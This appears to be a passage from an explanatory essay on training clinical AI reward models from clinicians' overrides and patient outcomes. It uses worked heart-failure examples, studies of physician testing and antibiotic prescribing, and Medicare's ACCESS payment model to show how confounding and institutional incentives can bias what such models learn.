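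If clinicians reject the scan, a developer may still find another outcome recorded for every patient, such as whether they had a heart attack in the following month.

### Sicker patients who get the drug

Hospital admissions can be observed after either a prescription or a referral, so the heart-failure example avoids the worst of the selective-labels problem. But each patient gets only one of the two, and clinicians don't choose between them at random.

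In an invented example, 1,000 patients have heart failure. Clinicians start the drug at once in 500 and refer the other 500. They are reluctant to let very ill patients wait, so most of the severe cases get the drug. The table shows how many patients then go into hospital.

| | Drug | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 12 of 150 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 84 of 350 (24%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
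| All cases, as treated | 96 of 500 (19.2%) | 60 of 500 (12.0%) |
| All cases, standardised | 14.4% | 18.0% |

Among both mild and severe cases, patients who got the drug went into hospital less often than referred patients. Overall they went in more often, because 70% of them were severe cases, compared with 10% of the referred patients. This distortion is called confounding by severity.

Standardising removes the confounding from severity by estimating what the rate would be if the whole group got the same treatment. The group has 600 mild and 400 severe cases. If all of them took the drug, the rate would be 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 24%, or 14.4%. If clinicians referred them all, it would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18.0%. The drug is therefore better by 3.6 percentage points, whereas referral looked better by 7.2 points in the raw figures.

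The corrected estimate is also much less certain, because it depends heavily on the 50 severe patients whom clinicians referred, who have to represent all 400 severe patients. The 95% interval for the drug's advantage runs from about −2.6 to 9.8 points, so 1,000 patients are too few to show whether the drug is better. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.6 to 5.6.

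If severity was never recorded, the developer has only the raw rates. Their difference is statistically significant, with an interval from 2.7 to 11.7 points in favour of referral. More data would only make this wrong answer look more certain. A check against these outcomes would pass a reward model that had learned to prefer referral and fail one that correctly preferred the drug.

A rough measure of severity is of limited help. If the record classifies 80% of mild cases and 80% of severe cases correctly, whatever the treatment, standardising on it still favours referral, by 13.0% to 17.7%. Even at 95% accuracy, the two actions are almost equal, at 15.4% for the drug and 15.6% for referral. Before trusting such a comparison, a developer should calculate how large an unrecorded difference in severity would have to be to reverse it.

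The measure must also be calculated from the stored copy of the data the system had when it made the recommendation, because a cardiologist's later examination could change a case's recorded severity from mild to severe. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a related error, called label leakage, in which a model predicts a patient's death from data showing that someone has just switched off the ventilator.

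Treatment can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In an example that Ghassemi and colleagues cite, patients with asthma who went into hospital with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model trained on those outcomes would learn that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and say that anyone who uses outcome-linked labels needs causal inference methods, including matching and weighting, but they don't develop these methods for overrides. They also write that if a patient goes into hospital while waiting for the cardiologist, this is direct evidence about the quality of the override. That claim is too strong for a single patient. In the invented example, 30 of every 100 severe patients go into hospital after a referral and 24 would do so on the drug.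 If the drug never causes an admission that a referral would have prevented, 24 of those 30 would have gone in on the drug too, so blaming the override for an admission would be wrong four times out of five. The developer should therefore estimate the effect of an action across many similar patients rather than judge a clinician's choice by one patient's outcome.

### Waiting for the result

The main harm of the referral is the wait, so the developer has to count hospital admissions from the day of the override. Suppose patients have a 3% chance of being admitted in each 30-day period without the drug and a 2% chance with it. Over 90 days, about 6% of those who start the drug immediately will be admitted, compared with about 8% of those who wait 60 days for a cardiologist before starting. A developer who counts 90 days from the first dose would find about 6% in both groups and miss the harm,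 because that count leaves out admissions during the wait.

Bad outcomes also tend to be known before good ones. The developer can label an admission on day 10 that same day, but must wait the full 90 days to label a patient as having stayed out of hospital. If the developer trained on the labels available after one month, all of them would be admissions. At each monthly update to the reward model, the newest overrides would still have incomplete labels. The developer can leave them out of the outcome check until their labels are complete, or use survival methods, which count each patient only for the days observed so far.

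The longer the wait for an outcome, the more other treatment the patient receives. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a patient starts the drug, and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, may then fall because someone also changed a diuretic. Ordinary adjustment for the diuretic can make the estimate of the drug's effect worse. If the patient needed less diuretic because the drug was working, comparing only patients on the same dose hides part of the drug's benefit. Statisticians have developed g-methods for this situation, which model each later decision as a response to the patient's condition at the time. These methods need a record of every such decision and the reasons for it.

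The record misses some outcomes because patients change insurers or go to a hospital outside the network. Singh and colleagues say that hospitalisations and deaths are the easiest to capture, and that a slow decline at home is the hardest. Whether an outcome is missing can also depend on the decision. If the cardiologists work for another hospital group, referred patients may go into that group's hospital when they get worse, and the clinic's record will show no admission, which would make referral look safer than it is. Before comparing outcomes, a developer should check what share of patients in each group can still be followed in the record at 90 days, and get death data from a national register if possible.

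### Judging heart-attack tests by their results

Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced most of these difficulties at once in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019; journal version 2022). The study covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians decided which patients to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries, by stress test or catheterisation. They tested patients in 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted as a positive result.

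They trained an algorithm to predict positive results from 16,405 facts about each patient, all available at the start of the visit. They used it only to find groups of patients about whom physicians might have made mistakes. To judge whether physicians had made mistakes, they looked at what happened to patients whom the algorithm hadn't seen in training.

Much of the testing was wasteful. About 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks like reasonable value, but it cost $1.35 million per year for the fifth of patients at lowest risk. The hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests under a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved.

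The untested patients were harder to judge because they had no test results. If the algorithm's predictions were right for them too, testing the high-risk ones would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as physicians found in that part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Some patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that physicians could see but the algorithm couldn't. When the researchers added these recordings, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so the physicians evidently had information that the algorithm lacked.

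Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients rather than filling in their missing test results. They checked whether each patient died or had serious heart trouble within 30 days, and used blood tests to confirm diagnosed heart damage. Under common emergency-medicine rules, doctors should consider a test when the chance of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. Together these two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients.

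Physicians might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for a stent. They would then still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps them choose medicines. Among high-risk patients who had neither the test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients in the same risk group. The lower rate suggests that physicians' private knowledge explains part of the gap but not all of it.

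For more direct evidence, the researchers compared shifts of emergency staff that test more with shifts that test less. Patients don't choose their shift, so those who arrive on different shifts should be about equally ill. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But for patients at high predicted risk, it cut deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

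The direction of that result is more convincing than its size. By one measure in the paper, the shifts that tested most tested high-risk patients only 3.1 percentage points more often than the shifts that tested least. If testing explained the whole fall in deaths, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life, although only about half of tests in this group lead to any treatment. By another measure, the difference was 26.5 points, and about one in ten of the extra tests would have had to save a life. The first measure would make sense only if high-testing shifts also helped these patients in other ways, or if the estimated fall in deaths is too large by chance.

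Estimates of how many more patients physicians should have tested are just as uncertain, ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they did test. Under the low estimate, the hospital would do 47% fewer tests overall, and 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients physicians currently don't test. In national Medicare claims, the researchers again found both kinds of error: 53% of tests were wasted, and the tests that physicians should have done but didn't equaled at least 18% of those done. But the claims contained no blood results or shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat the strongest checks.

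The definition of a positive test is open to criticism. If catheterisation finds a blockage and the cardiologist treats it with medicines alone, the study counts the test as negative, which exaggerates the waste. Mullainathan and Obermeyer correctly note that the opposite error, in which cardiologists insert too many stents, would hide waste. The calculation also assumes, as Obermeyer acknowledges in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, that there is no benefit in knowing that a patient isn't having a heart attack. Many patients and physicians would disagree, although it is hard to believe that reassurance is worth over a million dollars per year of life.

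A deeper objection is that these may not be errors at all. Mullainathan and Obermeyer model a physician who gains something from each test, a gain similar to the bonus b in the earlier model of choice. They conclude that incentives alone can't easily explain both over-testing and under-testing, because such a bonus leads physicians to test too many patients but never too few. That argument assumes the bonus is the same for every patient. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Rambachan shows that claims of this kind depend on assumptions about which features of a case may affect the decision-maker's preferences as well as the prediction.

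At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute this to psychology, since chest pain is the stereotypical symptom of a heart attack. But a physician who worries about lawsuits might also test these patients more, because missing a heart attack in someone with chest pain is harder to defend in court. If a crowded department also discourages testing in general, the two pressures could produce too many tests for chest pain and too few for nausea. The outcomes show that high-risk patients did badly without a test, but not whether the physician's judgement or the institution was responsible.

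The distinction matters when a developer tries to remove an incentive from a reward model. Shifts that tested less cut testing of the highest-risk patients almost as sharply as testing of the lowest-risk ones. Between high-testing and low-testing shifts, the testing rate fell by 87% for the lowest-risk patients, from 3.0% to 0.4%, and by 82% for the highest-risk patients, from 32.3% to 5.8%. Subtracting a fixed bonus from the score of every test could do similar damage. It would correct the model if physicians judged risk accurately and merely tested too readily. But if they also underestimate the risk in some patients, it would make the model even less likely to recommend a test for the people who most need one.

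## Comparing sites with different incentives

Subtracting a bonus from a score helps only if the developer knows how strongly the bonus influenced the experts. The developer can estimate this by comparing two sites that reward the same decision differently. The decision should have the same value to the patient at both sites, so if clinicians decide differently, the incentive is a likely reason.

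### Two clinics and two unknowns

Suppose two clinics have similar heart-failure patients. Starting the drug is worth 1 more to the patient than a referral, and λ, the weight clinicians give to the bonus, is 1. The bonus for referring is 1.5 at the high-bonus clinic and 0.5 at the low-bonus clinic. The fitted gap, which is the drug's score minus the referral's, is

gap = V − λb

V is the drug's advantage for the patient, and b is the bonus for referring. The gap is −0.5 at the high-bonus clinic and 0.5 at the low-bonus clinic, as in the earlier examples with these bonuses.

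From the gaps and the bonuses, the developer can calculate λ and V, the drug's value to the patient, even though both clinics reward referral. The bonuses differ by 1 and so do the gaps, so λ is 1. Adding the bonus back to the gap gives V = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 at the high-bonus clinic and V = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at the low-bonus clinic.

With 100 decisions per clinic, the 95% interval for V runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which is enough to show that the drug is better. Precision depends heavily on how far apart the bonuses are. If they were 1.5 and 1.3, the interval would run from about −3 to 5, and the developer would need nearly 40 times as many decisions to get the same precision as before.

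Now suppose that clinicians at both clinics were also trained to send heart failure patients to cardiologists, and that this custom favours referral by 1.2. The gaps fall to −1.7 and −0.7. They still differ by 1, so the developer estimates λ correctly. But the estimate of V is now −1.7 + 1.5 = −0.2, and the developer concludes that referral is slightly better for the patient. Adding a hundred more clinics with the same custom would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Even a clinic with no bonus would refer 55% of these patients.

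The method also fails if the clinics differ in something besides the bonus, or if the developer measures the bonus badly.

| What is true | Gap at high-bonus clinic | Gap at low-bonus clinic | Recovered λ | Recovered V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Patients at the high-bonus clinic gain only 0.6 from the drug | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Clinicians at the low-bonus clinic respond three times as strongly | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
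| The developer misses 0.5 of the bonus at the high-bonus clinic | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both clinics share a custom worth 1.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 1 | −0.2 |

Comparing sites is especially likely to mislead when clinicians differ in how strongly they respond to a bonus. Clinicians who own their practice may depend on each fee, so a small bonus could affect their referrals as much as a large one affects those of salaried clinicians. A clinic of owners with a small bonus would then refer at the same rate as a salaried clinic with a large one, and the developer would wrongly conclude that payment has no effect.

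If the developer records every bonus at half its true size, the error is harmless because the estimate of λ doubles and V is still 1. An error does matter if the developer misses a fixed amount at both clinics, because this has the same effect on V as a shared custom.

A third clinic provides a partial check. If its bonus is 1.0, its gap should be halfway between the other two. A gap anywhere else would mean that at least one assumption is wrong, though the developer won't know which. The check can't detect a custom shared by all three clinics, because it moves their gaps equally. Tracking clinicians who change sites, like the cardiologists in Molitor's study, won't reveal the custom either if every site they work at has it.

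### What has to differ between experts

Each clinic contributes one equation, so finding V and λ takes two clinics with different bonuses. If fees and fear of lawsuits have separate weights, there are three unknowns, so the developer needs at least three clinics, and fees and legal risk must not simply rise and fall together across them.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out similar conditions for decisions that unfold over time. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) let an observer watch the same agent in several environments and choose what tends to happen after each action in each one. They proved that a small number of well-chosen environments reveals everything about the agent's reward that behaviour can reveal. They also studied an observer who must choose environments from a fixed list.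 This is closer to the position of a developer, who can't set the waiting time for a cardiologist but can choose which clinics to collect data from.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered experts who usually but not always choose the better action. For one such expert, every reward that fits the behaviour has the form

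r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ measures how much the expert cares about later results. Because v can be any function, one expert's behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. A second expert with the same reward provides another expression for r, and the two must be equal. Cao and colleagues showed that this constraint can determine the reward up to a constant if the experts have different discount factors or work in sufficiently different environments.

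Paul Rolland, Luca Viano and colleagues (2022) gave an exact test for "sufficiently different" in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With ten states and two actions, two experts give 20 equations with 20 unknowns, because each expert has a value of v in each state. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if 19 of the equations are independent, the maximum possible. Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour (2024) showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passing this test isn't enough when the observer has only a sample of each expert's behaviour. The environments must then differ substantially, just as the two clinics' bonuses must.

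In all these theorems, the environment varies while the reward stays the same. They apply fairly directly to clinics with different waits for a cardiologist. A clinician who refers when the wait is two weeks but starts the drug when it is six months long reveals how much she cares about delay. A fee, however, changes what the clinician gains from the action, so to use differences in fees, the developer has to split the reward into a recorded bonus and an unknown value that all the experts share, as in the two-clinic calculation. A custom that every expert follows would still end up in that shared value.

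### When a difference in skill looks like a preference

The two-clinic calculation also assumes that clinicians at both sites are equally good at recognising who needs the drug and at managing it. If those at the high-bonus clinic are less experienced, they may refer more patients because they are unsure of the dose, and the developer will attribute the extra referrals to the bonus. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that skill tends to vary with contracts, and propose comparing organisations whose contracts differ but whose clinicians overlap in skill. For example, a developer could compare only internists with at least ten years' experience at each site.

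Feng and colleagues showed that doctors with different incentives can look less skilled as a group than they are. A single doctor can look less skilled than she is for the same reason, if she uses different cutoffs for different kinds of patient. Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in incentives. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found evidence of this among radiologists.

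Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays much more often than others, and Chan and colleagues found that those with higher diagnosis rates tended to miss more cases. Researchers usually explain differences in diagnosis rates by preferences, such as how much a doctor worries about missing a case. Preferences alone don't explain this finding, because if two radiologists are equally skilled, the one who diagnoses more should miss fewer cases.

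Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses it in 120 patients and misses 20 cases, while another diagnoses it in 180 and misses 30. The second radiologist is less skilled, because a more cautious reader with the same skill as the first would have missed fewer than 20. Chan and colleagues estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

Skill also affects how cautious a sensible radiologist should be. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than treating someone who doesn't have it, so a radiologist who reads X-rays poorly has good reason to diagnose more often. Two radiologists can therefore care equally about their patients and still diagnose at different rates.

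### Danish GPs and late laboratory results

Chan and colleagues could observe the truth only for some patients, so they relied on hospitals assigning X-rays to radiologists almost at random. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied antibiotic prescribing by Danish general practitioners (GPs). When a GP suspects a urinary tract infection, they may send a urine sample to a laboratory, but they have to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before the result arrives several days later. Whatever the GP decides, the laboratory reports whether the sample contained bacteria, which avoids the selective-labels problem for these patients.

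Ribers and Ullrich predicted each test result from national records on patients' health, work and households, then compared GPs' decisions for patients with similar predicted risk. A GP who diagnoses well prescribes more often to patients whose test later turns out positive. A GP who worries more about antibiotic resistance prescribes less to everyone, including patients with an infection. These differences let the researchers estimate skill and preferences separately for each clinic.

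On average, GPs valued the harm from resistance caused by one prescription at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across GPs. Danish GPs earn nothing from prescribing, so payment can't explain this variation. GPs also varied in skill, and over a third made no use of the information in patients' characteristics and history that the algorithm found predictive.

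The researchers then used their model to simulate three policies.

| Policy | All prescriptions | Prescriptions without an infection | Infections treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show GPs each patient's predicted risk | −25.4% | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Make GPs care more about resistance | −25.4% | −33.4% | −20.0% |
| Move prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients | −10.0% | −25.2% | No change |

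Ribers and Ullrich chose an increase in concern about resistance that cut prescribing as much as showing GPs the predictions did. But the increase left 675 more infections untreated, because GPs still couldn't tell which patients were infected. A developer who mistakes poor information for a bonus risks similar harm, because subtracting the bonus would change every patient's score without identifying who needs treatment.

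These results come from a model, and no GP in the study received a prediction. GPs also chose which patients to test. The researchers found little sign that this biased the predictions, but they couldn't observe what the GPs learned in the consultation. A laboratory test can show whether someone has an infection, but not how much weight antibiotic resistance deserves. If GPs all learned to worry too little about resistance, the 0.56 would include that shared norm.

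The figures come from a working paper dated November 2020. The two economists published a journal article on the same prescribing problem in 2024, *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*. They report that a different policy, splitting decisions between GPs and an algorithm, would cut prescriptions to patients without an infection by 20.3%. They also found that giving the algorithm every decision didn't improve on the GPs. These results support the view that GPs know things the records don't contain, but they don't confirm the working paper's figures of 25.4% and 44.4%.

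### Is aligned payment necessary?

Singh and colleagues make a much stronger claim about which sites developers should learn from. They argue that long-term outcome measurement combined with aligned payment is "a necessary condition for learning a reward model aligned with patient trajectory". They add that platforms under fee-for-service accumulate misaligned data however sophisticated their learning methods are.

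The two-clinic example is a counterexample to this claim. Both clinics reward referral and neither has an outcome-based contract, but the developer still recovers the correct V. Even with a single clinic, the ranking can still be correct if the bonus is small.

Singh and colleagues separate the effects of contracts from those of skill by comparing organisations with different contracts, so their method needs some of the fee-for-service data that they describe as misaligned.

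The claim that the record should include some outcome-based sites is more convincing than the claim that every site should be one. If clinicians at fee-for-service clinics almost never start the drug, their records will contain hardly any outcomes for patients who take it. An outcome-based contract could lead a clinic to hire a pharmacist and start the drug routinely, which would give the developer evidence that no statistical correction could extract from the other clinics' data.

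Aligned payment isn't enough either. When the shared custom is worth 1.2, a clinic with no bonus still has a gap of −0.2, so a model trained there recommends the wrong action.

### ACCESS in late 2026

Singh and colleagues consider ACCESS, the Medicare programme that pays for results in chronic disease, the closest contract to ideal. They describe it as paying according to whether each patient reaches a threshold. Each patient does get a yes-or-no result, which could serve as a training label. But CMS pays by the share of patients who succeed, so the value of one patient's result to the organisation depends on how its other patients do.

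ACCESS began in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report from the non-profit Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* reported that most of those selected had not treated Medicare patients before. An organisation in the programme can't also bill Medicare fee-for-service for the same patients during their year of care, so PHTI expects ACCESS to attract new companies more than traditional clinics.

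ACCESS sites are hard to compare with ordinary ones because a company that treats people through an app and a remote prescribing team differs from a family practice in its staff, tools and patients as well as its contract. The payments are also small. TechTarget reports payments of $180 to $360 for a patient's first year, while *Assessing ACCESS*, by the health-policy consultancy McDermott+, puts the top of the range at $420. PHTI argues that such low rates strongly encourage automation. If so, the programme may have fewer clinicians whose overrides a developer could learn from.

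No patient has yet completed a full year. The *CMS ACCESS Model Update* from the law firm ArentFox Schiff says that organisations must submit first measurements within 60 days of enrolment and final ones within 425 days. For a patient who enrolled on the opening day, the final measurements could arrive as late as September 2027.

CMS nevertheless announced an expansion of the programme in September 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). A heart-failure track will start in spring 2027, according to National Law Review's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model*, so the patient in the running example may eventually qualify through heart failure itself. Whether the contract then favours starting the drug promptly will depend on the outcomes CMS chooses to pay for. PHTI reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have also pledged to adopt similar payment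 by 2028.

ACCESS also has a control group that could help a developer, though Singh and colleagues don't discuss it. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about 10% of eligible patients to this group. These patients keep their usual Medicare care but can't join the programme for 12 months. Because assignment is random, a difference in hospital admissions between the groups can't be due to ACCESS organisations picking healthier patients from those who apply.

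The trial will measure the effect of the whole programme, including its technology and staff, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Control patients also don't provide overrides of an ACCESS organisation's recommendations, because the organisation isn't treating them under the programme. The trial could still show whether care under this contract leads to better outcomes, which a developer would otherwise have to assume.

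### What the payment thresholds reward

Payment thresholds create their own incentives. Suppose an ACCESS organisation has 100 patients and can earn up to $360 for each, or $36,000 in total. Under CMS's first-year rules, the payment rises from half at 25 successes to the full amount at 50, so each additional success in that range adds $720. Below 25 or above 50, another success adds nothing to that year's payment.

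An organisation with 60 successes might still want a 61st for the patient's sake or for its reputation, since CMS plans to publish risk-adjusted results. One with very few successes may lose its place in the programme. The threshold also rises with each year of participation, according to CMS, so the extra payment still stops, but at a higher point. A reward model that records only "outcome-based contract" as the context would assign the same incentive to an organisation with 30 successes and one with 60.

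Each patient's target creates a similar problem. Someone who starts the year with a systolic blood pressure of 160 can meet the target by reaching 150, although guidelines aim for less than 130. CMS describes this minimum improvement as a meaningful change but not the patient's ultimate goal. If the patient reaches 150, a further fall to 140 earns nothing that year. It may also make the next year's target harder to meet, because that target is based on the new reading unless the patient's blood pressure is already under control.

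A patient also has to meet every target that applies. If a patient has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four targets, the chance of meeting all four is 41%. Once a patient cannot meet the weight target, the organisation has no direct financial reason to lower that patient's cholesterol.

Although the payment is the same whether a patient reaches the target in month two or month eleven, Singh and colleagues argue that ACCESS rewards speed because an early success saves the organisation work during the rest of the year. That may be true for some patients, but CMS bases payment on results at the end of the 12 months. The organisation therefore has to keep the patient on target until then, and it must report blood pressure every quarter.

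McDermott+ notes that the flat payments don't adjust for how ill a patient is, which also gives organisations a reason to enrol people who need little care. They may also treat someone too aggressively to reach a target. CMS says it will monitor claims and clinical data for excessive treatment and may remove organisations that persist. As with New York's surgeons, the outcome measure could miss the patients who never enrol.

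The rule on substitute services matters most for referrals. CMS cuts an organisation's payment if more than 10% of its patients get certain services from other Medicare providers for the same condition. For example, a new physical-therapy evaluation for back pain would count if the organisation was already treating the patient's back. The cut can reach 25% of the full payment, but CMS applies only the larger of this cut and the one for missed targets.

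If cardiology visits counted as substitutes in the heart-failure track, referral could have a negative bonus. With a bonus of −0.5 and no shared custom, the fitted gap would be 1.5 when the true difference is 1. The model would recommend the drug even for patients for whom referral is better by up to 0.5. Such a site would be a poor sole source of training data, but combining it with the two clinics whose bonuses are 0.5 and 1.5 would let the developer estimate V at a bonus of zero from sites with bonuses on both sides of zero.

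### Varied incentives with outcomes

A developer can also use outcomes to detect a shared custom, even if no site has aligned payment. Suppose both clinics still follow the custom worth 1.2, and the developer has good estimates of how many hospital admissions the drug prevents compared with a referral. It prevents 2 admissions per 100 patients with mild heart failure and 6 per 100 with severe. Clinicians notice this difference, and each admission prevented per 100 patients adds 0.25 to V.

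| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions prevented per 100 patients | 2 | 6 |
| True V | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gap at high-bonus clinic | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Gap at low-bonus clinic | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Most clinicians refer in all four groups, so an ordinary reward model would always recommend referral. But the gaps can be used to correct it. For either kind of patient, the gap differs by 1 between the clinics, which gives λ = 1. At either clinic, the gap differs by 1 between severe and mild cases, so preventing 4 more admissions is worth 1, or 0.25 each. V is therefore 0.5 for mild patients. Adding the bonus back to their gap at the low-bonus clinic gives −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, which is 1.2 below V, so the custom must account for that 1.2.

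At this point the developer could rank the drug and the referral for mild and severe patients from outcomes alone. The overrides are most useful for patients with too few recorded outcomes, such as those with poor kidney function. If their gap at the low-bonus clinic is −1.9, adding back 0.5 for the bonus and 1.2 for the custom leaves −0.2, which suggests that the experts have a medical reason to prefer referral for these patients.

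This calculation still depends on accurate outcome estimates, comparable patients and clinicians who respond equally to the bonus. It also assumes that the custom is equally strong for every kind of patient and that admissions capture everything that matters to patients. If the custom favoured referral by 2.0 for severe cases instead of 1.2, the developer would conclude that clinicians care much less about admissions than they do. The estimate for patients with poor kidney function would then be −0.6 instead of −0.2, which would exaggerate the medical case for referral.

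## Combining preferences and outcomes in one reward model

A developer who has both overrides and outcomes needs a rule for cases where the two disagree. For example, clinicians may keep referring heart-failure patients even though later hospital admissions suggest those patients would have done better on the drug. An outcome anchor is any use of outcomes to constrain or veto what a reward model has learned from preferences. Developers can use outcomes after training, during training, or only for cases where the experts disagree. They can also model the institution's incentive and subtract it.

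### Outcomes as a veto

Singh and colleagues train only on clinicians' choices. They use outcomes only to check the finished model on held-out cases, and restart training if the model fails. This design suits data in which few overrides have a recorded outcome.

They keep outcomes out of the training formula to keep two sources of supervision separate. Clinicians' judgement determines the scores, and patients' outcomes provide an external test. Mixing the two in a single formula would cause what they call "contamination".

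This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a developer could train on some outcomes and keep others for the test, as with any other data. A better argument for the veto is that it limits the damage from bad outcome data. If sicker patients tend to get the drug, a careless comparison will make the drug look harmful. That error can distort every score if the outcomes are used in training, but if they are used only for a veto, the worst result is that a whole model is wrongly passed or rejected.

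Singh and colleagues don't keep the two sources completely apart either. Their formula for estimating competence uses only clinicians' responses, but their system blueprint adds each clinician's outcome history as an input. If a clinician's patients did badly, that clinician's responses could then count for less in training, so outcomes would affect the scores. This may be an improvement, since the competence estimate would no longer depend only on agreement with the model. But the developer would have to exclude the held-out patients from that history to keep the final test independent.

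The veto can reject a model but can't repair it. As the earlier example of a shared bonus showed, a restart that changes only the clinicians' weights may produce the same scores again. Repeated restarts also make the test less reliable. If a model with no real benefit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes is 23%. Models trained on the same overrides resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer should still keep a second set of held-out cases and use it only once.

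### A harmful model that passes

A veto based on the total can also miss harm to a small group. In this invented example, a reward model chooses treatment for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a kidney condition that makes the model's choice dangerous. The table compares the number of serious events, such as hospital admissions, under the model's choices and under the clinicians' own.

| | Clinicians' choices | Model's choices |
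|---|---|---|
| 950 other patients | 114 (12%) | 95 (10%) |
| 50 patients with the kidney condition | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 124 (12.4%) | 115 (11.5%) |

The model prevents 19 events in the larger group and causes 10 in the smaller one. It passes because the total falls by 9, and the total doesn't show the increase in the smaller group.

If the developer knows about the group, rejecting the whole model would be a mistake too. The system can use the model for the 950 patients and leave the other 50 to the clinicians, which gives 95 + 10 = 105 events, better than either column of the table. So the developer should apply the veto separately to each kind of patient and withhold only the recommendations that fail.

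Finding the group is harder than the table suggests, because each real patient gets only one of the two treatments. Suppose 25 of the 50 got the treatment the model prefers and 25 got the other, and that the two sets of patients are otherwise alike. The 95% interval for the increase in events then runs from about −5 to 45 percentage points, so even a doubling of the rate might be mistaken for chance. The developer needs about 80 patients on each treatment for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If 5% of patients have the condition, that requires about 3,200 held-out cases.

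Even the overall improvement of 0.9 points is uncertain. With 500 patients on each treatment, its interval runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better. A rule that rejects any model with a higher observed event rate would reject this one about a third of the time by chance alone.

Testing many groups for harm creates false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level and the model harms none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear harmed. It is better to choose a few groups before looking at the outcomes, on medical grounds or because the institution has a reason to treat them differently. Patients with poor kidney function, patients who live far from the clinic and those with the least profitable insurance would be sensible choices.

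Singh and colleagues propose one breakdown themselves, which is to calculate how often the preferred action led to better outcomes in each of their five categories of override. This could expose errors in the sorting, for instance if overrides classified as lack of skill turned out well for patients. It wouldn't find the 50 patients in the table, whose overrides could fall into any category. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no fairness constraint and would need one before large-scale use, and they ask developers to measure how complete their outcome data are for each subgroup. Without that measurement, a group that often goes to outside hospitals could pass the veto only because its admissions are missing.

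### A weighted sum of two losses

Outcomes can change the ranking directly if the developer includes them in training. A loss is the quantity that training minimises, and a simple way to combine two of them is

Loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × outcome loss

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of outcomes. The preference loss is the average error in predicting what clinicians chose. For the outcome loss, the developer could pair similar patients, one who started the drug and one who was referred, and record which did better. The Bradley-Terry formula used for preference pairs also applies to these outcome pairs.

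Take the earlier clinic where the drug is worth 1 more to the patient but clinicians choose it only 38% of the time. Suppose the patient on the drug did better in 73% of the outcome pairs, which corresponds to the true gap of 1. Training stops when the model's probability for the drug is the weighted average of the two figures:

σ(gap) = (1 − α) × 0.38 + α × 0.73

The drug scores higher once α exceeds about 0.35. At α = 0.5 its lead is only 0.22, well short of the true gap of 1, because half of the loss still rewards the model for predicting the clinic's habit. The model recovers the true gap only at α = 1, where the preferences have no influence.

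The developer can't choose α, the weight on outcomes, by testing on held-out data, because the best value will be close to 1 if the test data are outcome pairs and close to 0 if they are overrides. The developer has to decide how much to trust each source and defend that decision.

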